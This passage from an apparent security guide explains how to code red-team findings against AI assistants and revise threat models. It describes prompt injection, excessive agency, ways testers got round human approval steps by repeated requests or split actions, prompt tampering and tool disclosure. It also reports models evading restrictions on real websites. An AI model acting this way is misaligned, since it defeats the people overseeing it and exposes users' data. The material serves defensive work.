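| A fraud-detection model revealed customers' details (Cobalt) | Prompt injection | The model could read more data than its task required |
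| A flood of complex requests made a fraud-detection service unusable (Cobalt) | Denial of service | The service did not limit requests |
| A financial tool opened restricted data after a series of indirect requests (Cobalt) | Excessive agency | The company relied on the model to enforce the limits |

Two of these have the same label but need different fixes. The fraud-detection model needs narrower access to data, and the system that ran the script needs to be isolated.

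The reviewer chooses the code by asking which design change within the company's control would have prevented this finding and others like it. "The model followed a malicious instruction" doesn't qualify, because it is true of every successful injection. The reviewer records the model's name and version in a separate field so that the company can still compare models. If an attack needed two independent mistakes, the reviewer records both. Microsoft's scheme allows for this, since one attack can exploit several weaknesses and one weakness may need several repairs.

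The record should also include the attacker's starting access, the technique, the consequence, the date, the hours of testing, and the root causes that testers looked for but did not find. For ordinary software defects, the company can add a number from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of software weaknesses, such as CWE-918 for Microsoft's video defect. Invicti reports that OWASP's 2026 list includes an appendix mapping its ten risks to CWE and eight other frameworks, which helps when old reports use different labels.

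Two people should code the same findings separately before anyone relies on the totals. Simple agreement can flatter them, because they will sometimes agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If two reviewers assign the same code to 48 of 60 findings, or 80%, and would have agreed on 25% by chance, kappa is (0.80 − 0.25) ÷ (1 − 0.25), or about 0.73, which is good enough for planning tests. They should then read the 12 disagreements. If most involve the same two codes, the definitions of those codes are too vague.

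Suppose the insurer belongs to a group that has tested eight assistants and coded 60 findings:

| Root cause | Findings | Assistants affected, out of those checked |
|---|---|---|
| The application builds database commands from users' text | 22 | 1 of 8 |
| The application displays active content in replies | 12 | 4 of 8 |
| Nobody updates the components | 10 | 3 of 4 |
| Outsiders' text reaches a model with tools | 9 | 6 of 7 |
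| Credentials allow more than the task requires | 7 | 5 of 5 |

Database commands produced the most findings in the group, but all 22 come from one assistant, which probably needs a single thorough repair. Testers found excessive credentials in every assistant they checked for this problem, although it produced the fewest findings.

Five assistants are a small sample. If only 55% of the group's assistants had this defect, testers would still find it in all five about 5% of the time. The testers may also have checked those five because somebody already suspected a problem. Even so, the group should review the credentials of the other three assistants before paying for another round of database testing, since the review would take an administrator about a day.

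## Changing the threat model in the light of findings

The insurer has rebuilt its assistant, but its threat model still contains the assumption that only employees can supply text to the model. If another department copies the threat model when planning its own assistant, it will probably copy the mistake too. After the repairs, somebody therefore has to review the findings again and correct the threat model.

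### From a finding to a changed entry

The person who maintains the threat model takes the findings one at a time:

1. Name the assumption that the finding broke. If nobody had written it down, write it down now.
2. Decide what the threat model lacked, which may be an asset, an adversary, an entry point or a trust boundary. If a control failed, mark it as weaker wherever the model relies on it.
3. Re-rank every threat that depended on the assumption.
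4. Decide whether the change applies to this system, to others that share a component with it, or to all the company's systems.
5. Write a replacement assumption with a test for it, and record which finding prompted the change.

The first step is easy to skip. *The role of assumptions in STRIDE threat modeling* (2024) describes assumptions as an integral part of secure design that often gets little attention. The record in the last step matters to whoever inherits the document. *AsIf* (2024) surveyed 12 experts on industrial devices, and they saw traceable documentation and automation as the areas of threat analysis most in need of improvement.

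For five of the insurer's findings, the procedure gives these changes:

| Finding | Broken assumption | Change | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two roles could open medical reports through a group with the wrong members | The yearly review catches wrong permissions | Downgrade the review as a control | Every system that searches the document store |
| The index kept a moved record's old permissions | The index always matches the store | Add a trust boundary between store and index | Every system with the same index |
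| A claimant's letter reached a model with tools | Only employees can put text before the model | Add letters as an entry point, and doctors, repairers and lawyers as adversaries | Every system that reads outside text |
| A script contacted an unknown server | Scripts run in isolation | Downgrade the script runner as a control | This runner, with a quick check of any others |
| The assistant could approve requests for access | A person decides who may open a folder | Add the ticketing system as an asset | Every agent with a service account |

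The original threat model's only assumption about permissions was that retrieval respects them. In eight of the nine leaks retrieval did respect them, but the permissions themselves were wrong. The insurer therefore splits the assumption into two, that the permissions are set correctly and that the index stays up to date with them, and tests each separately. The permissions threat also moves from third place to second, because it requires no attack and exposed 12,000 reports to 340 people.

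The threat model's entry for the script runner needs a more precise change than the table suggests. The runner kept scripts away from the application's keys, and its only failure was letting them contact a server. Stealing credentials is therefore no easier than the insurer thought, but a script could have sent documents out until the insurer closed the connection. Nagaraja and Bahsi attach each control to the step it hinders and recalculate the whole path when the control changes. In their trees, a control makes a step harder without removing it, so the path stays in the model after a repair, and someone can raise its score again if a developer reopens the connection.

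### Threats that the first model left out

The insurer's testers reported nothing about altered system prompts, but the insurer keeps its prompts in a database, as McKinsey did with the prompts for Lilli. Wharton's *Two Early 2026 AI Exposures* (2026) recommends treating prompts and retrieval data as "crown jewels", with version histories, integrity checks and a way to undo unauthorised changes. It also suggests that after any incident a company ask whether someone altered the model's behaviour and whether it must recheck past answers.

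The insurer lists stored prompts as an asset and adds a threat in which someone edits the system prompt and the assistant starts quoting the wrong payout limits to every handler. The insurer assumes that only reviewed releases can change the prompt, which would guard against this. To test that assumption, an administrator changes one harmless word directly in the staging copy's database and checks whether anyone gets an alert. The entry is labelled "seen elsewhere" so that readers don't mistake it for one of the insurer's own findings.

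Wharton's article covers a second exposure, at Sears Home Services, where a researcher found unprotected databases of customers' conversations with AI agents. Some of the 1.4 million audio recordings ran for hours and included household noise from after the call had ended. A team drawing a diagram would have listed "calls" as the asset and missed the household noise. The insurer could avoid a similar omission by reading a few days of its own logs and listing what they contain.

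The other new threat is that an assistant doing an ordinary task, with no adversary involved, gets round a restriction and changes or reveals something it shouldn't, as Anthropic's models did on real websites. The insurer's own evidence for this is weak. In its detection exercise, the testers' script closed the 60 tickets, not the assistant. The exercise therefore showed that nobody would stop such an accident quickly, but not that the assistant would cause one. The threat still needs its own entry in the threat model because the insurer's main repair, the gatekeeper, doesn't help against it. The gatekeeper only keeps outsiders' text away from the model with the tools. The relevant controls are narrower permissions and better monitoring.

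### Assumptions that come with the repair

The rebuilt assistant accepts a claim number only if the sender is registered on that claim, and it takes the reply address from the claims database. The insurer now assumes that the sender's address is genuine and that nobody can change an address in the database without being noticed.

The second assumption makes the claims database a more attractive target. Before the redesign, someone who persuaded the call centre to change a claimant's email address could divert some correspondence. Now the same trick could lead a handler to send that person a claims file. The insurer adds this route to the model and asks the testers to also send a letter with a forged sender address and try to change a test claimant's address by phone.

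### Estimating how common a defect is

A company with many assistants can also revise the likelihoods in its threat model. Suppose a bank has audited 12 internal assistants, found defects in document permissions in five, and is about to test a thirteenth.

Five out of 12 is 42%, but the bank had some idea of the rate before it started, and 12 systems are too few to override that completely. A beta distribution, which describes uncertainty about a rate, can combine the two. Beta(*a*, *b*) has a mean of *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*). Before the audits, the bank's security team guessed that one assistant in five would have the defect and was far from sure, which Beta(1, 4) expresses. This prior carries as much weight as five earlier systems, one of them defective. To update it, the team adds the defective systems to the first number and the others to the second:

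Beta(1 + 5, 4 + 7) = Beta(6, 11)

The new mean is 6 ÷ 17, or 35%, and the 95% interval runs from about 15% to 59%. The prior still matters with so little data. A team that began with no opinion, Beta(1, 1), would now estimate 43%, while one that had been confident that the figure was 20%, say Beta(10, 40), would move only to 24%. The bank should therefore write down its prior before it sees any results, or people will be tempted to choose the one that gives the answer they want.

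Raising the estimated chance of a permissions defect from 20% to 35% changes the next test plan only if it makes a different test worthwhile. Suppose the full permissions test, with a matrix of roles and marked documents, costs $6,000, and a missed defect in a small assistant would cost $25,000 on average. If the test reliably finds the defect, it is worth paying for when the chance of a defect exceeds 6,000 ÷ 25,000, or 24%. At 20%, the bank would have checked only a few settings, but at 35% it should pay for the full test. For an assistant that holds customers' medical records, the possible loss is so large that the bank should have paid for the full test even at 20%, so the higher estimate doesn't change the plan.

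The estimate also helps with scheduling. If the next three assistants resemble the first 12, the chance that at least one has the defect is about 70%. The bank can book an administrator's time for repairs now, and have the test accounts ready on the first day instead of waiting two days for them.

The calculation treats the thirteenth system as another draw from the same pool, which is often wrong. Suppose six of the 12 systems used one supplier's index and six used another's, and all five defects were in the first group. With the same prior for each group, the estimates become 55% for the first supplier and 9% for the second. The overall 35% is then a poor estimate for either supplier, so the bank should check which index the new assistant uses before calculating the estimate.

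The 12 systems will also be a poor guide to the thirteenth if the bank audited them because somebody already suspected a problem, or if the thirteenth's developers have read the earlier reports and avoided the mistake. The thirteenth might access the document store with each employee's own permissions and have none of its own, in which case it couldn't have this defect, though it could fail in other ways. The 35% is also only the rate at which audits find the defect, so if they miss it in a fifth of the systems that have it, the true rate is about 44%.

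### What Lilli and Pale Fire imply for other companies

The Lilli case is a reason to add prompts to the list of assets and to reconsider threats that a company ranked low because the attack seemed laborious. CodeWall said that its agent needed two hours and $20 of model time. Even if the real effort was several times greater, RAND's lowest tier of attacker could easily manage it. The case is also a reason to rely less on scanning and a yearly penetration test, since by CodeWall's account both had missed the flaw for more than two years.

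McKinsey's public statement covers only the repair and the investigation, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company changed its threat model. The kind of attack was already known. MITRE had added the technique "Modify AI Agent Configuration" to ATLAS in September 2025, five months before CodeWall's test. A company that read the update carefully could have added altered prompts to its threat model before the McKinsey case.

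Pale Fire disproved assumptions about people as well as software. Block found that Google Meet notifies hosts when outsiders join, but doesn't notify people joining a meeting that another organisation is hosting it, so employees in the red team's fake training session had little to warn them that they had crossed a trust boundary. A threat model that relies on staff recognising outsiders should specify where staff would see that someone is an outsider, and testers can check whether that information appears there.

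Block's account is also the clearest public example of findings leading to changes, because it links the exercise to new calendar settings, visible recipes and revised response procedures. The account doesn't include a second exercise to test whether these changes would stop the same team. Readers also can't see which of Block's written assumptions changed.

### Whether findings changed the shared lists

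Companies also inherit changes from published lists of threats, so it matters whether those lists follow evidence. The strongest case is Microsoft's list of ways in which agents fail. Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) introduced the first version in April 2025. That version drew on interviews with practitioners, threat modeling with other companies and some early experience, and was largely a forecast. In June 2026 Microsoft revised it after a year of red-team work on deployed agents and added seven categories:

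- plugins, tool descriptions or other bought-in parts that carry hidden instructions
- instructions that look like part of the task but redirect the agent's goal
- an agent that claims false authority when it deals with another agent
- misleading images or screen elements, aimed at agents that operate a computer
- material placed early in a session that biases later steps
- abuse of MCP and plugin connections
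- disclosure of the agent's tools and internal design

Microsoft gave four reasons for the revision: red-team findings, the spread of open-source agents, flaws in MCP software and the arrival of agents that use graphical interfaces. One open-source agent, OpenClaw, launched in January 2026, and an audit soon afterwards identified 512 vulnerabilities. Some of the new categories would probably have appeared even without Microsoft's red-team work.

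The effect of testing is easier to see in a category that the first version already included, attacks that get round human approval. In the following year's tests, Microsoft's testers exploited this failure more consistently than any other. They wore people down with repeated requests, or split a harmful action into steps that each looked harmless. Microsoft now recommends that software write the approval message from the actual tool calls, so that a compromised agent can't misdescribe its own action. The insurer therefore has reason to treat the send button in its redesign as a control that needs testing, no longer as a dependable one.

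Microsoft says the year's findings confirmed some of its predictions and disproved others, but its announcement doesn't name the disproved ones. The announcement also describes frequencies as "high" or "very high" without giving counts. A company can use it to see the direction of the change, but not to put numbers in its own threat ranking.

OWASP's two lists depend more on judgement. OWASP (2025) based its first top ten for agents on input from more than 100 researchers, practitioners and vendors. The 2026 list for language-model applications was the first to use incident records as well as a vote. Steve Wilson, who co-chairs the project, told ReversingLabs that there had never been enough data before. Misinformation rose from ninth place to seventh, and unbounded consumption, where requests use too much computing power or money, rose from tenth to sixth.

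Wilson also says that three years ago the project's members thought prompt injection resembled SQL injection and that careful developers could largely avoid it. The new edition instead assumes that an attacker will eventually fool the model. Larry Maccherone of the software firm Lumenize objects to the restrictions that follow from this. He argues that an agent needs considerable freedom to find and repair its own faults, and that more approval steps won't make it secure. Microsoft's results support his point about approval steps, but they don't show that agents with more freedom repair themselves safely.

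Microsoft and OWASP now take leaked prompts more seriously. According to Invicti, OWASP widened "system prompt leakage" to "hidden context exposure", which also covers tool descriptions and retrieved policies. Microsoft explains that a leak from a simple chatbot mostly damages reputation, but an agent that reveals its tools shows the attacker how the system is laid out. Many of the most damaging attacks by Microsoft's testers depended on such details, which the testers often got just by asking the agent.

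ATLAS began with a catalogue that Microsoft, MITRE and 11 other organisations published in 2020. Real incidents and a vendor's research have driven much of its recent growth. MITRE developed the agent techniques added in September 2025 with Zenity, which sells security for agents. In February 2026, MITRE mapped OpenClaw incidents to ATLAS to find the techniques attackers most depended on (MITRE, 2026). Cunningham and Dotter describe more than 20 new case studies and a new process for reporting rapidly on major incidents. ATT&CK, MITRE's general catalogue of attacks on computer systems, gained AI-related techniques in October 2026 as part of wider coverage of recent attacks.

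Findings from inside companies reach these lists only when a company submits or publishes them, so the lists probably reflect public products and open-source agents better than a claims assistant that no outsider has seen.

### How practitioners keep threat models

*Threat modeling state of practice in Dutch organizations* (Verreydt, Yskout and colleagues, 2024) presents threat modeling as four questions: what system is under study, what could go wrong with it, how the company plans to respond, and whether the work was good enough. Test findings are the best evidence a company will get on the fourth question, but interviews suggest that many companies answer only the first three.

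In *An Exploratory Study on the Engineering of Security Features* (2025), 17 of 26 interviewees said they use threat modeling to help decide which protections a system needs. It was mostly informal, and they often repeated it when requirements changed. Those who relied heavily on cloud providers tended to check only whether the provider's security features were sufficient. A company that treats a purchased AI assistant this way could easily overlook poorly set sharing permissions on its own folders.

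*Threat Modeling of Cyber-Physical Systems in Practice* (2021), based on interviews with 11 security experts, found that organisations often don't update the threat model when they modify a system, and that they check the quality of their threat models mostly by peer review and checklists. The two studies may be less contradictory than they look. Somebody has to plan the work for a new requirement, which prompts a review of the threat model, while a small modification may not prompt one. If that is right, internal AI systems are at particular risk of having outdated threat models, because a supplier can change the AI model without anyone at the company having to plan any work.

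Neither study is about language models, but in *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026) applied three threat modeling methods for generative AI to a small German company's system. The system reads customers' emails and PDF attachments and produces market reports. The methods identified different threats, and gave limited support for threats from suppliers' software and from human behaviour, two of the areas where the insurer and Block had trouble. Seven developers then judged the methods, so the study is better evidence of what users think of the methods than of whether they prevent attacks.

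The researchers started with 337 papers and kept eight. Six of these tested a method on a case study, one offered a proof of concept and one studied usability. None of those designs can show whether revising a threat model after a test leads to fewer or milder defects later, and no published study seems to have shown this. Such a study would need a set of similar systems, with some owners revising the threat model after testing and others only fixing the defects found, and the same testers returning a year later. Until somebody does this, the case for revision rests on the argument that a company will probably build on a false assumption again if it leaves it in place. The argument is good, but nobody knows how large the benefit is or how much staff time it justifies.

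### Common mistakes

The root cause of a finding is a better guide to revising the threat model than the details of the last test, which a team may focus on after a dramatic finding. In the insurer's case, the claimant's letter mattered because outsiders' text reached an AI model with tools. Such text can also arrive in tickets, file names and calendar titles, so the team can write one entry that covers them all. If it instead added six threats about claimants' letters, it could spend most of its next budget on them and neglect the script runner.

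A clean result causes the opposite mistake. When the insurer's testers tried the assistant's addresses without an account, none of them answered, and a manager proposed deleting the threat. How far the result should lower the estimate depends on how good the test was. Suppose the team had put the chance of an open address at 20%, and the test would find one 80% of the time. After a clean result the chance is:

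(0.2 × 0.2) ÷ (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8) = 4.8%

Suppose there is a 20% chance, before testing, that at least one address is open. If testers check only the addresses in the documentation, and this would find an open one just 30% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance only to about 15%. Without the test, it stays at 20%. The threat model should record "tested, nothing found" separately from "not tested", with the date and the method beside each.

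A threat model copied from a published list can look thorough and still omit the company's own problems. *State of Threat Modeling 2024-2025*, a report by the community group Threat Modeling Connect, found that 88% of survey respondents used STRIDE, according to the Shostack + Friends Blog. STRIDE's six categories don't capture the claimant's letter well. Copying rankings is also risky. Improper output handling fell from fifth place to last in OWASP's 2026 list, although OWASP widened it to include programs that automatically fetch links in a model's reply. The insurer's data could leave through an image in this way. A company that adopted only OWASP's top five would have dropped the category even though it had become more relevant.

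Some teams never delete entries from their threat model. After three years the model has 200 entries, reviewers skim it, and the four that matter are hard to find. The insurer can retire the threat that the assistant approves its own access requests, because the assistant's service account no longer has the right to approve them. It should archive the entry with the reason for retiring it and the condition for restoring it, which here is any expansion of the account's rights. It should also keep running the regression test. Retired threats can return. In October 2026, MITRE restored a mobile technique to ATT&CK that had been missing since version 11, nine versions earlier.

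### When to review and retest

An annual review is too slow for a system that may gain a tool on any Tuesday, but a full review after every edited prompt would exhaust everyone. The insurer matches the response to the change:

| Change | What to reread | What to retest |
|---|---|---|
| New model or version | Assumptions about what the model can read or resist | Stored attacks, with enough attempts to compare rates |
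| New connector or tool | The table of inputs, and every threat that a tool could make worse | The new credentials, and marked text sent through the new route |
| Wider permissions or a new group of users | Threats ranked low because few people had access | Pairs of roles and documents for that group |
| Edited system prompt or retrieval settings | Nothing, unless a test fails | Regression tests |
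| A defect in a similar system or the same product | The assumption that it broke | That assumption |
| End of an accepted risk | The entry and its temporary safeguard | The original finding |
| Twelve months without a review | The whole model | Assumptions that nobody has tested that year |

Even an upgrade to a better model is a reason to review the threat model. When Bullwinkel and colleagues tested Microsoft's Phi-3 family, the larger models generally followed users' instructions more closely, which may also make them easier to jailbreak. If the insurer had closed an entry because "the model can't read encoded text", it would need to reopen that entry at the next upgrade, since the new model might be able to.

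Connectors need review even when the company hasn't chosen to change them. An update to Block's calendar connector happened to make the red team's attack fail, and a later update to such a connector could also make an attack work. Zhou points out that new model versions, prompt templates and documents can change a product's behaviour with no change to its code. A company that reviews the threat model only when developers release software will therefore miss some of these changes. The insurer's contract should require its suppliers to announce such changes.

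Developers are more likely to start a review if it is part of a form they already fill in. The insurer adds one question to its change requests: "Will this let the assistant read, change or send anything new?" If the answer is yes, the request goes to the person who maintains the threat model, who has two days to decide what needs retesting. That person also spends about an hour a month on the ATLAS update and copies an entry only if it fits a route on the insurer's diagram.

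### Measuring whether revision works

The insurer can learn more about whether its threat model has improved from the next test than from counting incidents, because one company has too few incidents and better monitoring raises the count. Its first threat model included five of the 16 findings (31%). If the next test produces nine findings and the revised model already included six of them (67%), the model has probably improved.

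This measure can mislead because testers who work from the threat model will mostly find what is in it, so the share can rise while other threats are still missing from the model. The insurer therefore reserves a quarter of the testing days for people who haven't seen the document, and calculates the share from their findings alone. If they keep finding defects that the model missed, the revision isn't working.

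The insurer can also score its own judgement. Before a test, the team writes down the chance that each assumption will fail. Afterwards it squares the difference between each forecast and the result (1 if the assumption failed, 0 if it held) and takes the average, which statisticians call a Brier score. Zero is perfect, and anyone who answers 50% every time scores 0.25. Had the insurer done this for its first four assumptions, the result might have looked like this:

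| Assumption | Forecast chance of failure | Result | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders cannot reach the interface without login | 5% | Held | 0.0025 |
| Retrieval respects document permissions | 30% | Failed | 0.49 |
| Only employees can put text before the model | 60% | Failed | 0.16 |
| Scripts run in isolation | 40% | Failed | 0.36 |

The average is 0.25, no better than answering 50% every time. Four forecasts are far too few to judge a team, but a few dozen, collected across several systems, will be enough to show a pattern. A team that regularly gives a 30% chance of failure to assumptions that then fail is too optimistic about its controls and should test more of them before launch.

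Two simpler figures show whether anyone is maintaining the threat model at all. One is the share of findings that led to a change in the model or a written reason for leaving it alone. The other is the share of assumptions tested in the past year. Both are easy to inflate. For example, a busy employee can write "no change needed" without considering the finding, so once a quarter the head of claims picks three of those entries and asks for the reasoning.

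The most important result for the insurer will come from testing the next department's assistant. If its designers start from the revised threat model and the testers still find that text written by outsiders can reach a model with tools, the revision will not have changed how the insurer's staff build systems.
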